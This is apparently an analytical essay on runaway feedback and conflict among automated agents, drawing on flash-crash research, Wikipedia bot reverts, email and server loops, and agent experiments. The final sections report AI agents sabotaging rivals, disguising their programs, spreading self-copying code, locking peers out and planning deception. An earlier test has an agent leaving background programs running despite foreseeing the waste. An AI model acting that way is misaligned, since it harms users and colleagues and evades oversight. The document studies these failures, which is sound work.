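Play is also less likely to settle when there are more players. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, α/β has to be above √(e(p − 1)) for play to settle, where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.3 for five and 4.9 for ten. Hammond and colleagues cite this work when they warn that chaos can become the norm as the number of agents rises.

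That conclusion now looks too general. In the games that Sanders and colleagues studied, every player's payoff depends on everybody else. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, instead placed agents in a network, where each deals only with its neighbours and every linked pair plays the same game. The agents use Q-learning and sometimes try actions that look inferior, at an exploration rate T. They are certain to settle if

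T > δ × ρ

where δ measures how far the two payoffs in a pair move together and ρ measures how densely the network connects the agents. If 200 agents stand in a ring and each deals with two neighbours, ρ is 2, and it would still be 2 with a million agents. If all 200 deal with one another, ρ is 199. In simulations on sparse networks, 200 agents settled even with little exploration, whereas the earlier work had reported failures with as few as five. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so dense groups may settle too. If one agent's gain is always its neighbour's loss, δ is zero and any exploration at all is enough, so opposed interests do not rule out stability.

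Chaos among learners is dangerous because nobody can predict what the group will do, and one test run may look nothing like the next. It is not a runaway in the strict sense, because the players' choices are probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and nothing outside the group has to stop them.

### Traders who mistake one another for news

Learning can produce a true runaway when agents learn from a price that they are moving. Bayraktar and Munk (2017) modelled this in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* to explain the very short crashes and spikes that are common in share prices. They cite a count of 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second and a half.

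In their model, each trader has to sell off a holding, or buy back a short position, by a deadline. It does not know whether the price has an underlying trend, so it estimates one from the price as it trades. It allows for the effect of its own trades and attributes any trend to other investors, but it assumes that they push the price steadily, however the price moves. When several traders buy faster, the price rises, and each mistakes most of the rise for a trend and buys faster still, so they are reacting only to their own earlier acceleration. Each trader is following the best plan given its beliefs, one of which is that a crash is impossible.

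For traders who are alike in the relevant respects, the price runs away if

ν²(KE − e) × tanh(½T√(κ/e)) / √(eκ) > 2

ν² is how unsure the traders are about the trend, K is the number of traders, and κ is their dislike of risk. E is the true effect of one trader's speed on the price, e is what each trader believes that effect to be, and T is now the time until the deadline. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. Half of the left-hand side is the loop gain at the start of trading, so the threshold of 2 corresponds to the usual loop gain of 1.

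In one of their examples, two traders have ν² = 2, E = 1, e = 0.75, κ = 5 and T = 1. The left-hand side is 1.11, and trading ends calmly. In another, ν² = 3, E = 0.5, e = 0.2 and κ = 1. The left-hand side is then 4.33, and the price runs away about 27% of the way to the deadline. Adding traders of the same kind can also make the price run away. In the calm example, a third trader would raise the figure to 1.997, just below the threshold, and a fourth would raise it above the threshold, to 2.88.

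A trader who is already sure of the trend, rightly or wrongly, ignores the price and adds nothing to this feedback. Learning from the market is usually a strength, but here it creates the feedback. Within the model, traders could correct for this by recognising that other traders' reactions cause part of the price movement, which again requires them to predict those traders correctly.

### Where the simple models fail

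Most of the stability conditions above come from linear models, in which doubling a change doubles the reaction to it. Such a model can show whether a small disturbance will grow, but not where the growth will end. Real loops have limits. In Theocharis's equations, the output of four firms swings between ever larger positive and negative values, but real firms can't produce negative amounts. Liu and colleagues proved that once the model rules out negative output, the firms always end up either at the balance point or in a cycle that repeats every two rounds, whatever their number and costs. Such a limit caps the swings but doesn't make the outcome good, since the four firms in the table still earn nothing.

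Linear models can also make a loop look safer than it is. In the arms race that settles at 10, suppose that both sides react at 0.9 to the first 20 units of the other's arms but at 1.2 to anything beyond that. Small disturbances still die out, but if a scare pushes both sides above 25, their arms grow without limit. Someone who had watched this pair only in quiet times would have measured a loop gain of 0.81 and concluded that the loop was safe. Faria and Martynyuk make the related point that, beyond the critical delay, the non-linear parts of the model determine whether the two sides fall into steady, bounded swings or whether the swings keep growing.

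The other weakness is that the agents in these models never change their rules. Bayraktar and Munk's traders revise their estimate of the trend, but they keep assuming that nobody else is reacting to the price, even as it grows without limit. A person would probably notice the mistake, as somebody at profnath apparently did. A capable AI agent might notice sooner, though experiments would have to show how such agents behave. But an agent that can drop a dangerous rule mid-exchange can also drop a safe one, so a loop gain measured last week may no longer hold today.

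## How far trading programs caused the Flash Crash of 2010

In Bayraktar and Munk's model, traders push a price out of control because each mistakes the others' reactions for news. Something similar may have happened to the whole US stock market on 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling. Researchers have since studied the day almost trade by trade, and they agree on most of what happened, but not on how much of the fall came from programs reacting to one another.

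### The market that fell first

The crash began in a futures market. A stock index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so investors who fear a fall can sell futures instead of their shares. The most heavily traded such contract was the E-Mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each E-Mini contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

Traders post offers to buy or sell in an electronic order book, and anyone who accepts an offer uses it up. When the offers at the best price run out, the price moves to the next-best offer. *Liquidity* is how much traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, so it depends on how many offers are waiting. Market makers supply many of these offers. They buy from people who want to sell now, sell to people who want to buy now, and try to hold little in between. High-frequency traders often do the same job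 much faster. Neither group had a duty to keep trading E-Minis when prices fell.

### Thirteen minutes down and a five-second pause

The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, which staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published that September. Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's summary of the findings, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

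At 2:32, a mutual fund group, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Less than a year earlier, the group had made a sale at least as large, using manual trading and several programs that also took account of price and time. In that sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

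High-frequency traders, market makers, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the first futures contracts. The arbitrageurs also sold shares, or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which passed the selling on to the stock market. High-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually hold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-Mini fell about 3%.

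The fastest part of the fall started at 2:45:13. In the next 14 seconds, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of trading. They traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were mostly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7%, and by 2:45:28 offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, or about $58 million, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

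At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to pause the market when a cascade of stop orders (instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level) was about to move the E-Mini's price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders, and an auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began to climb. The E-Mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23.

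### The loop through trading volume

The economist Donald Marron described the crash as positive feedback in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The fund's selling raised trading volume, and higher volume made its program sell faster. The 9% rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because heavy trading usually means plenty of people are willing to buy. But when intermediaries resell the same contracts to one another, volume rises without any new buyers.

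A simple equation shows how strong this loop could have been. Let m be the number of trades that result from each contract the program sells, including the first sale. Then, minute by minute,

new volume = other trading + 0.09 × m × old volume

The loop gain is 0.09m, so volume runs away only if each contract leads to more than 11 trades. If m were 10, the gain would be 0.9, and volume would grow almost eightfold in 13 minutes and eventually level off at ten times its starting level. The actual volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A loop with a gain below 1 could therefore have produced the whole surge, and some of the extra trading must have come from people and programs reacting to the fall itself. The official figures are not detailed enough to show whether this was a runaway in the strict sense, with a gain above 1.

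Even so, the loop greatly sped up the sale. Over the previous three days, the market had traded about 5,900 E-Minis a minute. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken two hours and 20 minutes to finish.

High-frequency traders probably added more to the selling by raising the volume that the fund's program responded to than through their own sales. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts. Nine per cent of that is 12,600, or 6,300 if the total counts each trade once for the buyer and once for the seller. Either number is much larger than their net sales of 2,000 contracts, although some of this trading would have happened without the fund. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) likewise links hot-potato trading to the program's speed. The burst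 of trading at 2:45:13 came too late to add much to the program's selling, because the market stopped 15 seconds later.

The program kept selling after the price turned upward. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in about the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier rate. Fast selling by this program was therefore not enough to make the price fall. The fall also required a shortage of buyers, and buyers came back after the pause. The timing suggests that the pause brought them back, though lower prices would have attracted some of them anyway.

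### How the fall spread to individual shares

While futures recovered, many shares kept falling. Some trading firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Staff worried that the price data were wrong, that their firms' losses were growing, and that exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firms holding one half of a paired position. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and some stopped trading.

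Sell orders then matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted only to meet a formal duty to quote. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $0.01 at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures pause ended. A few securities traded at $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from that price. Many of these were small investors' orders. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, cancelled these trades that evening. They let trades closer to the 2:40 price stand, including sales at half price.

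This stage involved little escalation. Programs withdrew from trading when futures fell, and each firm had good reason to be careful. Because many withdrew at the same time, almost no buyers were left.

### What the account records show about high-frequency traders

The most detailed evidence on who did what comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. They had records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which of more than 15,000 accounts were on each side. Among the accounts that traded a lot while holding little on the three days before the crash, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then tested, second by second, whether the link between these accounts' holdings and the price changed when the market fell.

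The link between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly during the crash, although the same link for slower market makers did. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and all intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sell order for 75,000 and had no large stock of their own to dump.

But the programs could have made the crash worse without changing how they traded. Bordeebook's program followed the same rule as its price rose from an ordinary level to $23.7 million. The loop gain depends on how everyone reacts, so a reaction that is harmless when many others are ready to buy can become dangerous once those buyers have gone.

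High-frequency traders' ordinary trading was also destabilising in some ways. On the three calm days, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step, a quarter of an index point, than in a second when it did not change. They sold in the same way when it fell. They were also good at exiting positions just before the price changed. They made about 34% of all sales to standing buy orders, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before the price dropped a level, and 15% just after the drop. The pattern was similar on 6 May.

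In a 2014 version of the paper, the team argued that this behaviour normally speeds up a price change by only a few milliseconds. Under stress, offers run out sooner, so high-frequency traders act even faster and use up more of the remaining liquidity. The team concluded that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The abstract and conclusion of the 2017 article omit this often-repeated verdict and make the narrower point that the traders' behaviour did not change. The team drew no causal conclusion from its regressions, which cannot settle the question because prices and holdings affect each other.

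The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent. After the first results appeared, the CFTC closed academic access to the records. Kirilenko and his co-authors thought other researchers would probably never be able to check their work.

Programs can also move together without reacting to one another. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the firms that bought from the fund generally used similar programs, so their behaviour became strongly correlated. If 16 programs all reach their limit and sell, the price falls even if each responds only to its own holdings. Hammond and colleagues worry about the same problem among AI agents built on the same model. Correlated behaviour could cause a crash just as well as a feedback loop could, but it would not be escalation.

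### Whether one large order was enough

Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, more than ten times the usual amount for that time of day. Long-term buyers took about 50,000, leaving a gap of 30,000, or about 34,000 by Kirilenko and colleagues' count. That is close to the 35,000 that the fund's program sold in those minutes, so without the fund, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way. But other sellers, who supplied more than half of the 80,000, might have behaved differently, since some were probably reacting to the falling price.

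Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some disputed the regulators' focus on the fund. The market-data company Nanex argued that the fund's program had never sold to existing offers to buy. If the program had only posted its own offers and waited for buyers, it would have put much less direct pressure on the price. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trading and found that half its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

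Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, propose a different weak point: the arbitrageurs who normally connect the futures market to the much larger market in shares. If they stop, a large seller of futures can sell only to people trading futures, and the price has to fall much further to attract them. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for such a breakdown "suggestive", and show that a breakdown can be extremely costly for the seller. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen compares the early signs of trouble to the mild waves that precede an earthquake's destructive ones.

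Arbitrageurs told the regulators that they were still buying futures and selling SPY or shares in the worst minutes. Their account and Menkveld and Yueshen's may both be partly right, since some firms could have continued while arbitrage between the markets weakened overall. If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, though, the crash is an awkward example for people who worry about tightly connected programs, because the futures price would have fallen so far because a connection broke, even if other connections had earlier carried the selling into shares.

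*The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) analyses the futures market's whole order book at millisecond intervals, including offers that nobody accepted, whereas the account records contain only completed trades. It blames the state of the market that afternoon combined with one large and badly executed sell order. This supports the regulators' explanation with different data, and gives the fund's program a bigger role than it gives high-frequency traders.

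### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) brought a case against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in the UK. He used a program that typically kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book at once, at prices one level apart. Placing orders without meaning to carry them out, as Sarao did, is known as spoofing. Other traders who see so much on sale may expect the price to fall and lower their own offers.

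The CFTC alleged that on 6 May this program ran continuously for more than two hours, right up to the sharp drop, and put close to $200 million of pressure on the price. Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor, concluded in a report for the agency, quoted in *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, that the program had contributed to the imbalance between offers to buy and sell. In a 2016 settlement, Sarao admitted that it had and was required to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

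Sarao's admission concerns the order imbalance and doesn't show that the crash would not have happened without him. His fake orders were about a twentieth the size of the fund's real order, and Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. Spoofing depends on programs that react to one another's offers, so the case is some evidence that such programs are easy to mislead. But Sarao meant to move the price, so his part in the day's events was manipulation, not an accident.

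### Later crashes

Bayraktar and Munk cite a count of 18,520 very short crashes and spikes from *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, by Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013). Johnson and colleagues counted a crash when a share price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They argued that at such speeds people drop out and crowds of competing programs take over. They inferred this from price patterns and a model, without records of who had traded.

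In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had already studied the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011. They attributed the mini-crashes to market rules and a type of order that lets one trader sweep through many price levels on an exchange at once. A single impatient trader could therefore cause a mini-crash without a feedback loop. The large count is good evidence that sudden price jumps were common, but weak evidence that programs were escalating.

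Larger crashes have had mixed causes too. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading, then quickly regained most of the loss. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements found that several factors contributed, including the time of day, when few people were trading, and a feedback loop in which traders who had sold options on the pound had to sell more pounds as it fell, to protect themselves.

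The crash in European shares on 2 May 2022 started with a typing mistake. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and a program began to sell the rest in portions. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8%. As in 2010, a program carried out a huge order in a thin market, but the 2022 order was an error, and the official account of the crash does not depend on a feedback loop between programs.

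### How far the programs escalated against one another

The best evidence of mutual reaction in 2010 concerns the fund's program and the high-frequency traders. The program sold, the traders resold what they had bought, and the program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Nobody intended this. As with the fly book, only one of the two rules drove the escalation. The high-frequency traders supplied the volume but kept their holdings within the usual limits, so their part was closer to profnath's than to bordeebook's.

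This loop probably made the fall faster and deeper. A crash that afternoon would have been much less likely without the fund's order, or with as many buyers as there had been in the morning. The Flash Crash, the best-known example of the coupling argument, therefore still supports it, but less strongly. Programs did more than pass on other people's selling, but nobody has shown that their reactions to one another account for most of the fall.

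The day is harder to describe as a conflict. The fund wanted protection against a fall in prices, and high-frequency traders had no reason to stop it from selling. Their programs did compete with slower traders for the last good offers and made those traders worse off, but they were built to do that. The most costly harm was accidental, and much of it fell on bystanders, such as small investors whose stop orders sold their shares at a fraction of the usual price.

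The crash also only partly supports the idea that more capable programs would have stopped in time. The fund's program was crude, and a minimum price would have interrupted its selling, as a maximum price would have stopped the booksellers. But the high-frequency traders' programs were among the most sophisticated in the market. They limited their owners' risk by selling quickly when they held too much, and because buyers were running out, those sales helped push the price down.

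## Whether programs that endlessly undo or answer each other are in conflict

In the fly book and Flash Crash cases, programs kept reacting to one another without clearly working against one another. Wikipedia's bots, which volunteers run to edit articles automatically, seem to be a better example of conflict because they often undo one another's edits. A study of these edits drew wide media coverage in 2017, much of it about bots at war. Other researchers then examined what the bots had been doing and found that most of them were maintaining the encyclopedia.

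### Counting what bots undo

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016, published in PLOS ONE in 2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined every edit in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years. They measured disagreement by counting *reverts*, edits that undo someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of an article. To find reverts, they computed a short code, or hash, from the full text of each version. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had restored the earlier text, and they counted it as a revert of whoever made the first change in between. Because nobody had to read the articles, the team could cover 1,549 bots and millions of people.

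Over the decade, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each on English Wikipedia, 185 on Portuguese and 24 on German. Human editors on English Wikipedia reverted each other only about three times on average, but bots edit far more than people do. On English Wikipedia, about one bot edit in 500 undid another bot's work, compared with about one human edit in 13 that undid another person's.

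The stronger evidence of fighting was that bots tended to revert each other in turn. This happened in 46% of the pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, compared with 9% of human pairs. Reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The team concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because volunteers create them individually and have no formal way to coordinate with other owners. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, co-author Taha Yasseri said this was surprising because, unlike competing trading programs, the bots all had the same goal of improving the encyclopedia.

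### What the reverts were for

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that these reverts were fights. They collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. They read the changes and surrounding discussions in selected cases, then sorted the full set using the short notes that bots leave with their edits. Two routine tasks accounted for 95.8% of the reverts: updating links between language editions and fixing redirects, which are pages that send readers to an article with a different title.

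One of their examples concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in its title. A redirect page with a plain hyphen in its name still pointed to the old title, which redirected to the new one. Within five hours, a bot called Xqbot pointed the hyphen page straight to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot pointed the hyphen page back to the original title. This restored the page's earlier text exactly, so it counts as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. Fixing the other redirects to the same article produced 24 more reverts within a few minutes.

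If two owners had disagreed about the spaces and each had written a bot to enforce their preferred title, the bots could have left the same 25 reverts. In fact, Xqbot and DarknessBot ran the same code for this task, and each would have made the other's edits if it had reached the page first. They shared the work of cleaning up after people who had changed the title.

Routine work can also produce a long back-and-forth. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice and another removes it once the lock expires, so the two bots can appear to be in endless conflict on a page that is often locked. On the page for reporting vandals, some bots add reports and others remove those that administrators have handled. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on that page. The largest apparent attack came in March 2013, when Addbot undid 146,614 contributions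 by other bots. Its owner had permission to remove old links between language editions because a central database had made the links unnecessary.

On English articles, 93.2% of the reverts were the only one between the two bots on that article. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 46% of pairs reverted each other in turn, because Tsvetkova and colleagues counted pairs that had done so anywhere in the encyclopedia, while a fight over a text has to take place on one page. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4% of the reverts on articles were real conflicts, and their best estimate was about 0.5%. The lower figure includes only reverts they could not explain as routine, that came within 180 days of the original edit, and that belonged to a series between the same two bots on one page.

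Their estimate may be off because a bot's note describes what its programmer meant it to do, which may not be what it did, although they also checked random samples of the actual edits. The estimate also depends on the period they chose. Reverts between bots on English articles peaked in 2013 at more than seven times the 2010 level, probably because of clean-ups like Addbot's. This routine work lowers the overall share of conflict, so the share may have been higher in the decade that the original study covered, though conflict would still be rare at several times 0.5%.

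*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a later review co-written by two of the original authors, accepts that reverts between bots rarely show direct conflict. Yasseri (2024), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, still describes persistent conflicts between bots and attributes them to conflicting guidelines. The dispute is not quite over, but Geiger and Halfaker have the better evidence because they looked at what the edits were for.

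### The bot fights that were real

In July 2016, two bots had a very minor accidental conflict over references. AnomieBOT repaired broken references, and CyberBot II was meant to add archived copies where the original web page had disappeared. Because of a bug, CyberBot II deleted part of the reference instead, AnomieBOT put it back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article. Their owners agreed completely about what both bots should do, and CyberBot II's owner switched it off and fixed the bug soon after hearing about it.

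Mathbot and FrescoBot also reverted each other 41 times on a page, but over a longer period, from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot wrote links in a longer format and FrescoBot shortened them, which made no difference to the text that readers saw, and nobody noticed for more than two years. In another case, an administrator renamed a category of articles but forgot to remove an old redirect. Cydebot moved the articles to the new category and RussBot moved them back, each following a different instruction from the same community.

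Some bot fights reflect a real disagreement between people. Mathbot also maintained lists of mathematical topics with links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, and other bots kept changing those links. Mathbot's owner defended the lists as useful, and the other bots' owners refused to make an exception. Each side would have been glad to see the reverts end, but with the links as it wanted them. Dozens of people argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed to keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

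Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. The moves in these fights also did not get stronger over time; for example, CyberBot II's last deletion was the same kind of edit as its first.

### Programs that keep answering each other

Two programs can also keep triggering each other without undoing anything. Suppose two colleagues set up automatic out-of-office replies to every message. If one emails the other just before leaving, the first automatic reply prompts a second, which prompts a third, and so on.

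*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out an internet standard to prevent programs from endlessly answering each other. Programs must not blindly answer every message. They should label their own replies as automatic and should not answer messages that carry such a label. An out-of-office program should also wait several days, by default seven, before sending the same notice to the same person again. The label helps only if one program adds it and the other checks for it, but the waiting period stops a rapid exchange even if only one program observes it.

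An ordinary email loop has a gain of 1, because each message leads to one more. Moore also warns of a "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, in which a message triggers several others and each of those triggers several more. That pushes the gain above 1, so under the standard an automatic reply should generally go to only one recipient.

The same problem exists in some basic internet services, such as those that look up web addresses, set computers' clocks and transfer files. *Loopy Hell(ow)* (Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, 2024), a paper from the German research centre CISPA, reports that many servers answer an error message with another error message. Two such servers can answer each other forever. Internet routers discard any message that has been passed along too many times, but this does not stop the loop, because every reply is a new message and the count starts again.

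The team sent harmless test messages to servers, recorded the replies, and worked out which pairs would keep answering each other. They relayed messages between a sample of these pairs and stopped each exchange once it passed 25 messages. They identified about 296,000 vulnerable servers, which could form billions of pairs. In a separate laboratory test, a server that looks up addresses and one that transfers files looped because each treated the other's error messages as garbled requests.

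An attacker can start such a loop with one message that carries a forged return address. CISPA's *Loop DoS*, which announced the discovery in March 2024, reported no known real attack of this kind but warned that even the attacker could not stop a loop once it had begun. Some servers send several replies to a single message. If two servers each sent two replies to every message, the number of messages would quadruple with each round trip and pass a million after ten, if none were lost. Although the attacker intends harm, the two servers' owners have no quarrel with each other.

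An agent built on a large language model can understand the messages it receives, so one might expect it to notice a pointless exchange. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, investigated this after a false alarm in which two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other. Their owner panicked and shut one of them down, but it later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The team then tried to create a real loop between two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the language model Kimi K2.5.

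A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. That is under 7,000 tokens a day, so the waste was small. The task had no stopping point and neither agent ended it. Flux scheduled a program to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. But the researcher had asked for the exchange, so the case does not show that agents fall into such loops by themselves. The conversation also turned into a joint project, in which the two agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other.

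Other tests with Ash had mixed results. When a researcher asked it to check its files until nothing had changed, it stopped after about three minutes. But when the researcher asked it to keep updating a file and watch for the file going out of date, Ash started two background programs that would run forever. When asked what would happen if it did this for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that it would waste resources and that the programs would be hard to shut down. It then left both programs running and offered to build a larger version. This is a small piece of evidence that an agent's ability to foresee the problems with a runaway loop may not be enough to make it stop the loop.

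### Telling a conflict from a loop

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any loop between programs:

1. Are the programs' aims incompatible? A program's aim here means whatever it works towards as it actually runs, bugs included.
2. Does each side's move set the other back?
3. Do the moves get stronger?
4. Would the people behind both programs prefer the exchange to stop, even if neither side got its way?

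A loop is clearly a conflict if the programs have incompatible aims and their actions set each other back. If the actions also get stronger, the conflict is escalating. People's preferences distinguish accidents from fights that somebody wants to win and from useful work that merely looks like a fight.

| Loop | Incompatible aims? | Setbacks on both sides? | Stronger moves? | Would both sides' people prefer it to stop? |
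|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xqbot and DarknessBot | No | No | No | No, the work is useful |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | Yes, because of a bug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mathbot and the bots enforcing link guidelines | Yes | Yes | No | Only on their own terms |
| Automatic email replies | No | Only wasted resources | Only more messages, if one triggers several | Yes |
| Servers answering errors | No | Only wasted resources | Only more messages, if one triggers several | Yes |
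| Ash and Flux | No | Only wasted resources | No | Probably |
| Amazon's fly book | Only the exact formulas | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Flash Crash: the fund's program and high-frequency traders | No | Partly, through the falling price | Yes | The fund probably, the traders unclear |

The server loops are the hardest to classify. If error messages overloaded both servers, each would be doing the other harm that neither owner intended, which fits a literal reading of accidental conflict. But there is a practical reason to treat them differently from AnomieBOT's case. Either server could stop first and lose nothing, as could either bookseller, whereas the references would have stayed broken if AnomieBOT had stopped first.

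None of these loops combines incompatible aims with moves that get stronger. The programs that escalated were not clearly fighting. Wikipedia's bots did fight, but they did not escalate, probably because they had so few options. A bot that restores a reference can only restore it again. It cannot rewrite its rival's code, and nobody has programmed it to look for a stronger response. An agent that can run any command on a shared computer has many more ways to stop a rival from interfering, so the mildness of Wikipedia's bot fights is weak evidence about how such agents would behave.

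## What AI agents do when their goals collide

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, an agent built on a large language model can write programs, run them and change who has access to a computer. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which it gave such agents incompatible tasks on a shared machine. The agents fought, using stronger moves as the fight went on.

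### Three languages for one program

The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an online service that users never see, written in Python. Each copy had to move this backend to a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

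The backend could not be written in all three languages, so an agent that installed its own version undid another's work. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. This was a mistake, but acting on it soon made it look true, because each time an agent restored its work and added something to protect it, the next agent met another obstacle that somebody had evidently put there. Agents began to shut down one another's programs, disguise their own, and spread code that copied itself. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, so part of the fight could continue without further decisions by the agents. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to pass its version off as a rival's so that the rival's guard program would leave it alone.

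This was clearly a conflict, unlike the fly book or the Flash Crash. The agents had incompatible aims and set one another back, and a user who had asked for a new version of a program would not have wanted any of this.

One agent's reasoning suggests that foresight may not stop such exchanges. The agent, which ran on Mythos Preview, noticed that it could take away the others' access and described the idea as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed this against an endless contest that would leave the service unusable. Unlike the booksellers' programs, the agent could see where the loop was heading, and it treated that as a reason to consider force.

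### How the runs ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force when an agent locked the others out, and as settled by passivity when all but one agent refused to go on. A truce meant every agent agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with the two older models remained unresolved.

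Agents made peace when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of these runs they removed their harmful code, left apologies, explained the clash and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had "behaved badly" itself.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done, and the agents settled into a truce. On a service with real customers, the sabotage would have done its damage by then. Such a truce also depends on the winner's restraint, because agents that have lost their access can do little to make the winner restore it.

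In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the codebase. Fearon's argument that a deal beats a fight depends on the two sides being able to divide what they dispute, but the agents had only one backend, and each wanted it in its own language. A contest with agreed rules avoids this problem by giving each side a chance of winning everything in dispute. Three evenly matched agents would each have a one-in-three chance of winning either a fight or a tournament, but each does better with the tournament because it destroys nothing.

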